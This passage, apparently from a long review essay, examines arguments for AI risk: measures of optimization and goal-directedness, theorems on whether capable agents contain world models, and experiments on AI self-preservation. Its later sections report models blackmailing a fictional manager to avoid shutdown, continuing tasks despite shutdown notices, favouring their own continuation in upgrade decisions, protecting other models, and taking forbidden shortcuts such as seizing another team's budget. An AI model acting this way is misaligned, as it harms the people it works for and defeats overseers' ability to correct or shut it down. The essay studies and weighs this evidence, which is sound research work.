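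Researchers can interfere with a real AI agent by deleting a file it needs or giving it a false result, then see whether it still completes its task and which kinds of interference it fails to overcome. Such tests measure how robustly the agent reaches one outcome under the conditions tried.

Turning the definition into a measure of how much a system optimizes is harder. Suppose someone adds a thousand irrelevant variables to a system's description, and all of them reset to zero after one step. The range of starting points becomes enormous while the target stays the same size, so the system seems to be a far more powerful optimizer. *Defining optimization* also notes a version of Shah's problem, which is that one could call whatever a system ended up doing its target. Flint's definition partly avoids this by requiring the system to reach the same target after a disturbance.

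A more lasting difficulty is that Flint's definition covers so many things. The ball in the valley is an optimizing system, but it does not seek power or model the world. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, report that broad formal definitions of an agent have the same problem and may include thermostats and even soap bubbles. Buck's complaint that a concept of "system" broad enough to cover everything is empty partly applies here too. Flint's definition is useful for classifying systems, but the dangerous properties would have to come from something more specific than optimization.

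### A measure of goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turned the idea that goals should help with prediction into a formula. In their example, cheese is on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse moves towards it 80 percent of the time. They first draw up a causal model linking the cheese's position, the mouse's move and whether it gets the cheese. Then they propose a utility function, here 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

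An agent can pursue a goal without being good at it, so they consider every level of success the mouse could have. For each level, they find the most random behaviour that would achieve it, which avoids assuming anything else about the mouse. They then pick the version that best predicts what the mouse does and compare it with a prediction that gives each direction a 50 percent chance. The best version predicts the right direction with a probability of 0.8, so the score, using natural logarithms, is

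0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19.

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores ln 2, or about 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two directions. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. Doubling the utilities does not change the score, so the measure avoids one of the problems with bits of optimization. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is equally unlikely to be an accident, though the paper notes that this score could easily be made negative.

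If nobody knows the utility function, the method can search a class of them for the one that best predicts the system's behavior. If the class is too wide, the triviality problem returns. The robot that always twitches gets the maximum score for a utility function that rewards twitching, so the result is informative only if the researchers had a reason to consider some goals and exclude others. Unlike Shah's construction, the measure does distinguish the robot from a system that acts at random, which scores 0 for every goal.

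MacDermott and colleagues tested their algorithms only in small experiments. Applying the measure to a language model with access to a company's servers would require a causal model of what its actions do and a list of goals it might have. Scores can also be higher when there are more decisions to predict, so one cannot directly compare a mouse's score with the language model's.

### Later criticism and later measures

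Rajcic and Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) that no such measure can be objective. In one of their examples, the goal is to get cheese but there is none, so wandering at random does as well as any other behavior. They first take this to show that the definition is too permissive, but MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that a system scores 0 for any goal it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this in a footnote and reply that 0 is also the highest possible score in that case.

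Their other examples are more damaging. The mouse's goal might be to eat this piece of cheese, to eat any cheese, or to stop being hungry, and in a simple maze all of these predict the same moves. To tell them apart, one would have to swap the cheese for other food or feed the mouse first. If there are two mice, each may choose its move by guessing what the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out. Most of the AI systems that people worry about would work among people and other AI systems, so their situation is closer to the two-mouse case.

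Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. This dependence on a model does not make it unscientific, since a car's speed also depends on a frame of reference. But physicists have an exact rule for converting speeds between frames. Nobody has such a rule for goal-directedness, so two researchers who start with different models of the same system may have no way to reconcile their scores.

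Two newer methods avoid some of these problems by measuring something narrower. In one, from 2025, Tom Everitt and colleagues estimated language models' abilities from small tasks, calculated how well each model could do on a larger task if it used those abilities fully, and compared this with its actual performance. Most of the models they tested fell short of what their abilities allowed. The method produces a usable number for real models and distinguishes a lack of ability from a lack of effort. But because the researchers supplied the goal, it measures only how well a model pursues a goal it is given, not what it would pursue on its own.

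Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera instead looked inside neural networks. They assumed that rare rewards produce more goal-directed systems, so they trained some networks with frequent rewards and others with rare ones. They then trained classifiers to tell the two kinds apart by their internal activity. A successful classifier may have detected goals, or only some other trace of how the network was trained. Ruling out the second explanation would require an independent way to identify goals, which the method was meant to provide.

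The claim that capable agents maximize utility functions therefore has the same measurement problem as Zeeman's model of the Gartree riots, but in a milder form. Researchers can now measure how well a given goal explains a system's behaviour in a restricted setting, but they cannot measure how much of an optimizer a system is in general. To test the claim on real AI systems, they could infer a utility function from some of a system's choices, as others have begun to do with language models' stated preferences. They could then check whether it predicts the system's actions in new situations better than a model based on habit or imitation. If it does so more often as systems become more capable, that would support the claim without relying on any theorem about money pumps.

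## Whether capable agents must contain a model of the world

The argument for AI risk also relies on the claim that capable agents contain a world model, without which they could not foresee being switched off. This claim comes directly from cybernetics. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), Ashby and the engineer Roger Conant tried to prove that nothing can control a system well without modelling it. AI researchers have since proved several theorems with similar conclusions, so we can check whether the newer proofs fix the faults of the original.

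### The good regulator theorem

In Conant and Ashby's setup, a regulator responds to the state of a system, and the two together determine an outcome. At an airport, for example, the control tower is the regulator, and the system includes the positions of the aircraft and the fuel in their tanks. Regulation succeeds if the outcome varies as little as possible. They measured this variation by the outcome's entropy, which is zero if the outcome is always the same.

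Suppose an unheated room would reach 16, 18 or 20 degrees by evening, depending on whether the day is cold, mild or warm. A thermostat with an outdoor sensor can make the heater add 0, 2 or 4 degrees. The best rule is to add 4 on cold days, 2 on mild days and nothing on warm days, so the room always ends up at 20. Now suppose the heater has two identical elements, and the thermostat picks one at random whenever it needs 2 degrees. The room still ends up at 20, but Conant and Ashby would call this thermostat unnecessarily complex.

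They proved that the simplest of the best regulators always responds to a given state with the same action. If a regulator varies its action in some state in a way that changes the outcome, it could reduce the entropy of the outcomes by always choosing the action whose outcome is more common overall. The best regulators therefore vary their action only when the outcome is the same, as when either of two heating elements would warm a room equally, and the simplest don't vary it at all.

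Conant and Ashby called such a regulator a model because each state of the system corresponds to one of the regulator's actions. But people usually expect a model to help them make predictions, and a list of three heater settings doesn't help them predict what will happen if someone opens a window. If the room were so well insulated that its temperature never changed, the best thermostat would do nothing in any weather, and it would still count as a model because "do nothing" is also a fixed rule. Low entropy also doesn't mean that a regulator achieves anything useful, since a thermostat that keeps the room at 40 degrees does as well by this measure as one that keeps it at 20.

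Conant and Ashby were the first of many people to read too much into their theorem. After listing many possible definitions of a model, they admitted it might seem that "one could make practically any assertion one likes", including the one in their title, by adjusting the definitions. They still concluded that designers of regulators now had to make models, and that the theorem founded a "theoretical neurology" because the brain must learn by modelling its environment. According to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, their paper has more than 1,700 citations.

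An ordinary household thermostat does not fit the theorem well. It has no outdoor sensor and switches the heating on only after the room has cooled. Conant and Ashby considered this kind of control inferior, and their proof assumes that the regulator responds directly to the true state of the system. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the result to regulators with imperfect knowledge. One reader objected that a real thermostat keeps a room at the chosen temperature without modelling or learning anything. The author replied that the theorem was a toy model, useful for studying agents but not for building thermostats. The article also warns that such theorems concern only how a regulator responds to its inputs and imply almost nothing about its internal structure.

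### Two repairs

Wentworth, who made the prediction about bacteria, called the 1970 paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he had ever seen on a mathematics paper. His *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) gives the regulator a memory. The regulator receives some information, stores part of it, and only later learns which decision it has to make. Wentworth assumes that it decides optimally and stores as little as it can.

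Suppose a heating controller reads the weather forecast at noon and receives its task in the evening. One forecast implies a 10 percent chance of frost and another 30 percent. If the only possible task is to report whether frost is more likely than not, the controller can store the same thing in both cases. But if it might instead have to decide whether to drain a pipe, it has to remember which forecast it read. Draining the pipe costs $10 and prevents $50 of damage if there is a frost, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of frost is above 20 percent.

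Wentworth proved that if the possible tasks are varied enough to separate every pair of forecasts with different implications, the smallest sufficient memory contains exactly the probabilities of the system's states, given what the regulator has observed. This is much closer to what people usually mean by a model. The theorem does not apply directly to real AI systems, because none of them decides perfectly or stores the bare minimum. But it does show that an agent might need a model because it doesn't know in advance what it will have to do.

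A newer version applies to far more regulators but has a weaker conclusion. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, call an agent a good regulator if there are starting points from which it and its environment will always stay within some set of acceptable states. For a thermostat, the acceptable states might be those in which the room is between 19 and 25 degrees. They proved that an observer can interpret any such agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently as it acts and receives new information.

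Virgo and colleagues' theorem also covers a doorstop, whose one "belief" never changes. They accept this, and say that a model belongs as much to the observer as to the system. Interpreting a detective as having beliefs is informative, because those beliefs change with every clue. But Virgo and colleagues don't yet have a measure of how trivial a model is. The theorem applies to anything that does its job, so until someone finds such a measure, it can't help anyone predict what a capable AI system will be like inside.

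### Agents that cope with change

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) of Google DeepMind studied a stronger kind of competence. Their agents still make good decisions after someone changes their environment, without retraining. They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. The correlations seen on the old ward may no longer hold, so to judge which patients are at risk, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms.

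Richens and Everitt proved that, in almost all environments, we can work out the causes and effects among all the variables that influence an agent's utility from the agent's decisions. The proof assumes that we know which decisions the agent would make after every change of a certain kind, including random mixtures of changes, and that these decisions are always optimal. We adjust the mixture of changes until the agent's preferred decision switches, as the heating controller's does when the chance of frost passes 20 percent. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model has small errors and may omit weak causal links.

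The proof assumes that the agent can cope with changes to any variable in its environment, which is a demanding condition. It also assumes that the agent's decisions do not affect the environment in ways that matter to its utility. This is reasonable for a program that classifies X-rays, but not for one that runs a company. Richens and Everitt expect that researchers can remove the second assumption.

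### Reading a model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related theorem for agents that do affect their environment. They were partly responding to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an intelligent machine does not need an internal one.

They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that its rules never change, that the agent can always see the current state, and that every state can be reached from any other. The agent accepts goals of up to *n* steps in a set order. For each goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1 and a perfect agent would succeed half the time, this agent must succeed at least 45 percent of the time. The agent does not have to satisfy any axioms of rationality.

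Suppose a robot that tries to climb a ramp succeeds 70 percent of the time, and a researcher wants to infer this number from the robot's choices. The researcher has it try the ramp ten times and offers it two goals, to succeed at most *r* times or to succeed more than *r* times. The robot's first move commits it to one of them. If *r* is 6, "more than six" is the better choice, with a 65 percent chance of success. If *r* is 7, "at most seven" is better, with a 62 percent chance. A robot that always chooses the better goal therefore switches when *r* reaches 7, from which the researcher can infer that the median number of successes is seven and that the probability must be near 0.7.

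The researcher can repeat this for every state, action and result. The resulting table of probabilities is what Richens and colleagues mean by a world model. If *P* is a true probability and *P̂* is the estimate, they proved that

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For the ramp, with δ at 0.1 and goals of up to 101 steps, the error is at most about 0.07. To guarantee an error below 0.01, the robot would need to handle goals of about 4,700 steps. The guarantee is especially weak for rare events. With the same 101 steps, the estimate for something that happens once in a thousand tries could be off by almost five times its true probability.

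The theorem does not cover agents whose only goals must be achieved with their next move. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that action is to work. Richens and colleagues proved that even if the agent always chooses the best action, its choices put no limits on what any of the probabilities could be. A household thermostat reacts to the present temperature and never has to plan, which helps explain why it is such a good counterexample to the 1970 title.

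They also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The method still recovered fairly accurate models, and the average error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

### How far the theorem reaches

Today's AI agents accept a huge variety of goals and can carry out long tasks, so they meet the most important condition much better than earlier systems. But they see only part of a changing world, and they are much better at some tasks than others. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that this unevenness is unavoidable. They prove that an agent whose choices are not optimal and depend only on its goal and the present state will exceed any given failure rate below 100 percent on some sufficiently long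 goal. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which sets a maximum goal length, but it matters because the recovered model's accuracy depends on long goals.

Lu and colleagues therefore give guarantees for one part of the model at a time. An online shopping agent might model the checkout form accurately and the rest of the site poorly. For the robot's ramp, with a failure rate of 10 percent and *n* = 100, their bound on the error is about 0.03. However, their procedure needs the true probability as an input, so it can check an agent's model against known facts but cannot uncover unknown ones.

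Other researchers have relaxed the assumption that the agent sees everything. Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* does so for environments that can return to an earlier situation. Cifuentes's *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) proves a version that also allows agents to choose at random, provided that δ is below one half. This version applies even to an agent that can see nothing. Cifuentes explains that such an agent can choose the likelier goal with its first move and then move at random, because it has unlimited time and will eventually make all the required attempts. It only needs to know the relevant probability and do some arithmetic. The result might not hold if the agent were penalized for taking too long.

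As this example shows, the test goals closely resemble direct questions about probabilities. An agent that always chooses well between "at most six successes" and "more than six" must have the relevant information, but people seldom give AI systems tasks like this. Richens and colleagues answer that their proof needs only a small set of simple goals and that other sets would probably work too. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only that agents perform well on average, which is more realistic. But Nayebi says that no theorem can guarantee that an agent will make distinctions its goals never test.

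The agents in these theorems also differ from the ones in the argument for AI risk. Omohundro's chess robot has one goal, whereas the theorem relies on observing how an agent responds to many goals. In the environment with 20 states and 5 actions, a fixed rule for pursuing a single goal picks one action for each state. Writing down that rule takes about 46 bits, which is far too few to record as many as 2,000 probabilities with any accuracy. An agent with one goal may still contain a detailed model, but its choices alone would not prove that it does.

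The theorem also requires every state to be reachable from every other, so it does not cover permanent events such as being switched off for good. The versions by Cifuentes and Nayebi keep this requirement. An agent that foresees ordinary obstacles can probably foresee shutdown too, but this does not follow from any of these proofs.

Richens and colleagues say they proved only that the information is present, not that the agent uses it to plan. Evidence that the agent uses it has to come from other methods. Richens and Everitt describe a 2022 experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues on a language model that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Li's team found a record of the board in the network's internal activity. When they altered this record, the model's predictions changed to match the altered board, even for positions unlike any in its training data.

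The 2025 paper goes too far when it suggests that its theorem could "explain away" theories that trace intelligence to scarce resources or complicated social lives. A theorem about what an agent must know does not explain why only some animals came to need that knowledge. Conant and Ashby overreached in a similar way when they extended their claims about regulators to the brain.

### Do different networks learn the same model?

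If capable systems have to model the same world, their internal representations might grow more alike. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT proposed the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which holds that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They compared 78 vision models and found that the more capable ones had more similar representations.

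Huh and colleagues also compared vision models with language models, using about a thousand captioned pictures. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly, then counted how many of those were also among the ten most similar when a language model represented the captions. The overlap increased with the language model's ability but reached only about 16 percent, compared with about 1 percent expected by chance. They left open whether 16 percent is strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement.

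In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues found stronger evidence among models that represent text as long lists of numbers. They translated one model's lists into another's without any examples of the same text represented by both models, which would be very difficult unless the two models arranged texts in similar ways. In the best cases, the translated lists had a similarity of about 0.9 to the second model's own lists, where 1 is a perfect match.

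Fabian Gröger and colleagues reported in 2026 that some of the apparent convergence came from how it was measured, because larger networks tend to get higher similarity scores even without real resemblance. When they corrected for this, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the networks still overlapped somewhat in which items they placed close together.

One of Nayebi's theorems shows that if two agents make almost no mistakes on the same tasks, and neither stores more than it needs, they must draw the same distinctions, although they may encode them differently. But today's models could also be alike because they learn from much of the same internet data and often have similar designs. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare capable networks with little overlap in their training data or design.

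### Models and goals

The newer theorems improve on the good regulator theorem because they define a world model as something that can be used to predict the effects of actions, and because most of them allow for agents that make mistakes. They support the claim that an agent that succeeds at a wide range of long tasks will contain much information about the parts of the world those tasks depend on, but not that every powerful optimizer has a world model or that an agent's model covers everything.

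We could not infer an agent's goals even from a perfect copy of its world model. Richens and Everitt proved that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions for any utility function over the same variables. A detailed model of a company's computer network is as useful for defending the network as for breaking into it. Similarly, an agent that can predict when someone will switch it off could use that knowledge to prevent the shutdown, or to finish and save its work in time. Richens and colleagues can recover a model from an agent's choices only because they already know which goals it is pursuing. Some researchers hope to build systems that model the world without pursuing goals, and others want to extract the world models of capable agents to check whether the agents' plans are safe.

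## What experiments on AI models show

Researchers can study which goals a language model has, and how far it will go to achieve them, by giving it a task, putting an obstacle in its way, and recording what it does. We cannot derive these facts about any trained system from theorems about power or world models. Altair would give such experiments little weight, on the view that existing models do not display the phenomenon. But Omohundro made his predictions about sufficiently advanced systems of any design, and researchers can now test several of those predictions.

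Some models have behaved as Omohundro predicted, including by resisting shutdown, but it is harder to tell why. The main rival explanation to instrumental convergence is imitation. A language model first learns to predict a vast amount of human writing, including accounts of people clinging to their jobs, novels about machines that refuse to be switched off, and essays explaining why a machine might refuse. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) present a current version of this theory in *The Persona Selection Model*, arguing that a model learns to simulate many characters at this stage and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a model may resist shutdown because its character would, whether or not resisting helps it achieve anything.

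If a model resists shutdown because shutdown would prevent it from achieving a goal, it should stop resisting when staying on no longer helps it achieve that goal. If it resists because it is imitating a character, its behaviour should depend more on the character and the kind of story the situation resembles.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

In the best-known experiment, "Agentic Misalignment" (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave models access to a fictional company's email. A model could work out from the messages that a manager planned to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair. Models from several companies threatened to reveal the affair unless the manager cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96 percent of runs.

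The models often justified this with an argument very close to Omohundro's. One model wrote that its goal was to serve American interests, that decommissioning would stop it from doing so, and that it therefore had to act.

Other results fit the theory less well. Most models still resorted to blackmail when they had no explicit goal and the emails described a replacement with exactly the same priorities. Bostrom thought that software would care more about preserving its goals than about surviving, so a successor with the same goals should be nearly as good as staying on. Some models doubted that the replacement really had the same priorities, which would give them a reason to resist it. Others asserted that self-preservation was critical, or invented a rule that allowed it.

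Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the manager in about 55 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in only 6.5 percent of those in which it called it a test. This counts against the idea that it was only playing along with an obvious fiction, although it may simply have behaved better when it suspected that someone was checking.

The scenario was deliberately dramatic. A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team said the point was to have results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). An experiment like this can show that a behaviour is possible, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use.

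In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic later considered three possible causes of the blackmail: safety training had accidentally encouraged it, it had spread from training in other skills, or safety training had left a gap. They now think the gap was largely responsible. Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, with no examples of the model using tools to carry out a task. They argue that when the model met an unfamiliar situation, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story usually does.

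The researchers have some good evidence for this. In a related test where the model could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A new name doesn't change what the AI stands to gain, so instrumental convergence doesn't explain the difference. The researchers also trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about AIs that behave well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't written to address blackmail. That drop is less decisive evidence, because the stories may have given the model scruples that stopped it from blackmailing even when it stood to gain, just as Thorstad's scruples stop him from robbing a bank.

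A system that imitates a character who reasons like Omohundro's robot will do much the same damage as the robot. But if imitation is the cause, developers could prevent the damage by teaching the system to play a better character. That training would be much less reliable if any capable planner could rediscover the advantages of blackmail for itself.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research ran an experiment in a much plainer setting in 2025. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, and each model had to request the next problem. Partway through, the model saw a notice that its next request would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still went on to later problems. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the three most capable models, o3 and GPT-5 from OpenAI and Grok 4 from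 xAI, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown had priority over any other instruction lowered its rate to 2 percent.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team suspected that the models were confused about which instruction mattered more, since the user wanted both the answers and the shutdown. The team built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When warned that a shutdown might come and told to comply, the model complied immediately in 84 percent of 1,000 runs. When the instructions also made clear that shutdown took priority and explained how to comply, it complied every time, even when the notice said that a newer model would replace it. The same instructions worked every time for o3 and o4-mini. The team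 did not test Grok 4.

Gemini's written reasoning suggests another source of confusion. In 89 percent of the runs where it had received the warning and still did not comply at once, that reasoning raised the possibility that the notice was part of the puzzle.

In another version, the shutdown order came only after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models always complied. A model that valued survival for its own sake would have had just as much reason to resist then, so this is good evidence against a strong general wish to survive. But instrumental convergence doesn't require such a wish, since Omohundro's chess robot would have no reason to resist shutdown after finishing its last game. Palisade's researchers agree that the models were mainly trying to finish the task, and say they never claimed otherwise.

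Ambiguous instructions and instrumental convergence can therefore both be part of the explanation. The ambiguity may explain why a model gave the maths problems priority, and convergence may explain why it then resisted shutdown. People still disagree about how reassuring it is that clearer instructions worked. If people can simply tell a system which goals come first, they have a powerful way to control it. But they would have to anticipate every harmful act that might help with a task, and these tests covered only shutdown, which the researchers had already anticipated.

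Thorstad gives several reasons why Palisade's results are weak evidence of a catastrophic risk. No one would have suffered significant harm if a model had kept running, the researchers studied a single task, and clearer instructions can remove the effect. He also argues that the problem lies largely with Grok 4. This is true only when the models are told to allow shutdown. Without that instruction, GPT-5 and o3 resisted about as often as Grok 4, and people will not always think to give it. His other points are sound. The experiment supports Omohundro's prediction about a robot that someone tries to unplug mid-game, but it does not show that a model would resist shutdown if resisting led to disaster.

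### Resistance without a task to finish

Other researchers have looked for self-preservation where no unfinished task explains it. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and Moresca (2026) asked 23 models to decide whether a software upgrade should go ahead. Each model took the role of the current system in one version and its proposed successor in another. The facts were the same in both, so an impartial judge should give the same answer. Across 1,000 scenarios, most models let their role override the facts more than 40 percent of the time. As the current system, they tended to invent drawbacks of switching that they dismissed as the successor.

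People show this bias too, so imitation predicts the result at least as well as instrumental convergence does. The bias became weaker when the researchers described the successor as a continuation of the same system, and stronger when they described it as a competitor. This fits Bostrom's view of what matters to software, but it also fits imitation of people, since an employee might mind handing over to a protégé less than to a rival. Models that reasoned for longer showed less bias, which is more informative because defenders of instrumental convergence usually expect a system to notice more reasons to survive as it reasons further. The bias therefore looks more like a prejudice that careful thought can correct than a conclusion models reach by reasoning.

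Researchers at the University of California found that models also act to protect other models from being shut down. They suggested this might come from patterns in human data, since people try to save loved ones and even strangers (Fortune, 2026). They also raised the possibility of "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents". Under Omohundro's argument, a system has a reason to protect another only if the other is useful to it, so imitation is the simpler explanation here.

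Training on text alone can also make a model self-preserving. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers trained models on single answers that treated the model's continued operation as worth protecting. One such answer, to the question "Are you alive?", said that shutdown would lose unfinished work and accumulated knowledge of the user. The researchers then tested the models in 36 longer scenarios, in which another model talked to them about matters such as shutdown and replacement. The trained models argued for their own survival there too. In one conversation, a judge gave the model 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, although it had neither refused to cooperate nor deceived anyone. This shows that models can acquire the tendency without working it out from a goal, though it doesn't show how ordinary models acquired it.

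### Whether usefulness makes a difference

To separate instrumental reasons from habit, researchers need to change how useful an action is while leaving everything else the same. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) came closest to this. The researchers built seven realistic computing tasks, such as keeping an online service running on a tight budget or submitting an analysis before a machine's scheduled shutdown. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's budget or interfering with the shutdown. They ran ten models three times on eight versions of each task, for 1,680 runs, and mostly used automatic checks of the computer's final state to decide whether a model had taken the shortcut.

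Models took it in 86 runs, or 5.1 percent. The table gives the number for six of the versions, each with 210 runs.

| Version of the task | Runs in which a model took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 |
| The same, with critical stakes | 4 |
| The same, with critical stakes and existential framing | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
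| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |

When the shortcut was permitted, models took it much more often if it helped with the task. When it was forbidden, they took it most often if there was no other way to succeed. Raising the stakes made almost no difference. These results favour an instrumental explanation, because models acting out stories about desperate machines would probably have misbehaved more when the stakes were higher.

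But they fit another kind of imitation equally well, because human employees also bend the rules when the official route fails. In 74 of the 83 cases that a separate review of the logs confirmed, the model had tried the official route first. For example, when safe measures left one team 500 credits short, the model GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team without approval and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the same shortfall and left the task unfinished.

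GPT-5.5's response was much more common. Even when the official procedure was blocked, models avoided the shortcut in 173 of 210 runs. Two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of all the shortcuts taken, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took one. When the researchers repeated the blocked version with the Gemini models, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs, but in only 4 of 18 after a reminder of the policy. Giving them an approved way to report the problem had the same effect. Such large differences between capable models suggest that training currently matters more than capability.

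In Thorstad's terms, this supports a weak form of goal pursuit, and it also supports goal realization, because the shortcuts did help. It does not support catastrophic goal pursuit, and the researchers found no direct evidence that any model was planning strategically against its users. They also did not test convergence, because each shortcut served only the task the model was given. Testing convergence would require offering the same resource to models with many different goals and seeing whether most of them took it.

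### Does training on results produce instrumental goals?

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting results, so it might turn an imitator into something more like a planner. In "Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer" (2025), Yufei He and colleagues found that models trained this way were more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Their test, InstrumentalEval, has 76 scenarios involving goals such as avoiding shutdown, making copies of oneself and hiding unwanted behaviour. Another model judges the answers. But the models they compared came from different companies and differed in many other ways, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap was due to reinforcement learning.

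In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) avoided this problem by following a single model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. The model's developers have released copies from many stages. The model first learned from example answers, then from pairs in which one answer was better than the other. In the final stage, reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could check, as in mathematics and coding.

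| Stage of training | Answers judged instrumental |
|---|---|
| After example answers | 25% |
| After pairs of better and worse answers | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22% |
| Final model | 12% |

More than half of the rise came before reinforcement learning began. The peak at step 200 may be partly due to chance. With 76 scenarios, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, and two judges agreed on only 55 percent of the answers at that step. The later fall is more convincing, because 13 answers changed from instrumental to harmless between the first stage and the last, and only 3 changed the other way. The rate for a larger model from the same family also fell, from 36 to 22 percent.

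This is the opposite of what we would expect from He and colleagues' result. A defender of the theory could answer that a model solving a maths problem has no use for money or survival, and that the theory is about agents with larger goals. That is a fair answer, but it also means that an increase in the rate would not have been good evidence for the theory, and that He and colleagues' finding is much weaker evidence for it.

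InstrumentalEval also has a weakness that affects both studies. In one scenario, the model is organizing a climate conference that some sceptics plan to attend. The prompt asks how it would deal with them, including any steps that humans might not notice at once, so a model that suggests a discreet step may just be answering the question. Alparslan and colleagues found that the tone and framing of the prompts explained about 15 percent of the variation in scores and could not account for the fall, but they tested only simple, linear effects of framing.

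### Do preferences become more consistent?

Yudkowsky predicted in 2021 that capable networks would come to choose roughly as expected utility maximizers do. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested a similar claim in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer.

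Because a model's answers can vary, they gave each outcome *x* an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ². The chance that the model prefers *x* to *y* is then

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *x* has an average utility of 1, *y* has an average of 0 and both variances are 1, the model should choose *x* about 76 percent of the time. The researchers fitted these numbers to some of a model's choices and used them to predict others.

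The predictions were more accurate for larger models. A model choosing at random would have circular preferences among three outcomes 25 percent of the time, but the largest models had them less than 1 percent of the time. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its possible results. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 percent of the time.

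Yudkowsky deserves some credit for this, since nobody had built such models when he made his prediction. But people's preferences among such outcomes are mostly consistent too, and a larger model can imitate them more accurately. Mazeika and colleagues also found that models' values became more similar as the models got larger, probably because they had learned from much of the same text. Imitation easily explains this similarity, whereas the orthogonality thesis gives no reason to expect capable systems to share final goals.

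One experiment by Mazeika and colleagues comes close to distinguishing between the two theories. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a different sum after a delay of up to five years. If someone discounts future money by a fixed percentage for each month of delay, their preferences stay consistent as time passes. People instead tend to discount hyperbolically, being most impatient about short delays. Someone might prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. After 30 days they would change their mind, and a trader could charge them for switching. If the coherence argument is right, more capable systems should lose this weakness. But larger models fitted hyperbolic discounting better and fixed-percentage discounting worse, as we would expect if they were imitating people. The test involved only money, and the researchers left out models whose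 answers formed no clear pattern.

Mazeika and colleagues found mixed results on power and goals. Models of all sizes moderately favoured outcomes that would give an AI power without coercion, but most larger models strongly disfavoured coercive power. Larger models were also less willing to have their values changed in future, as Omohundro and Bostrom would expect. The researchers do not claim that current models actively resist such changes.

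### Whether the preferences guide behaviour

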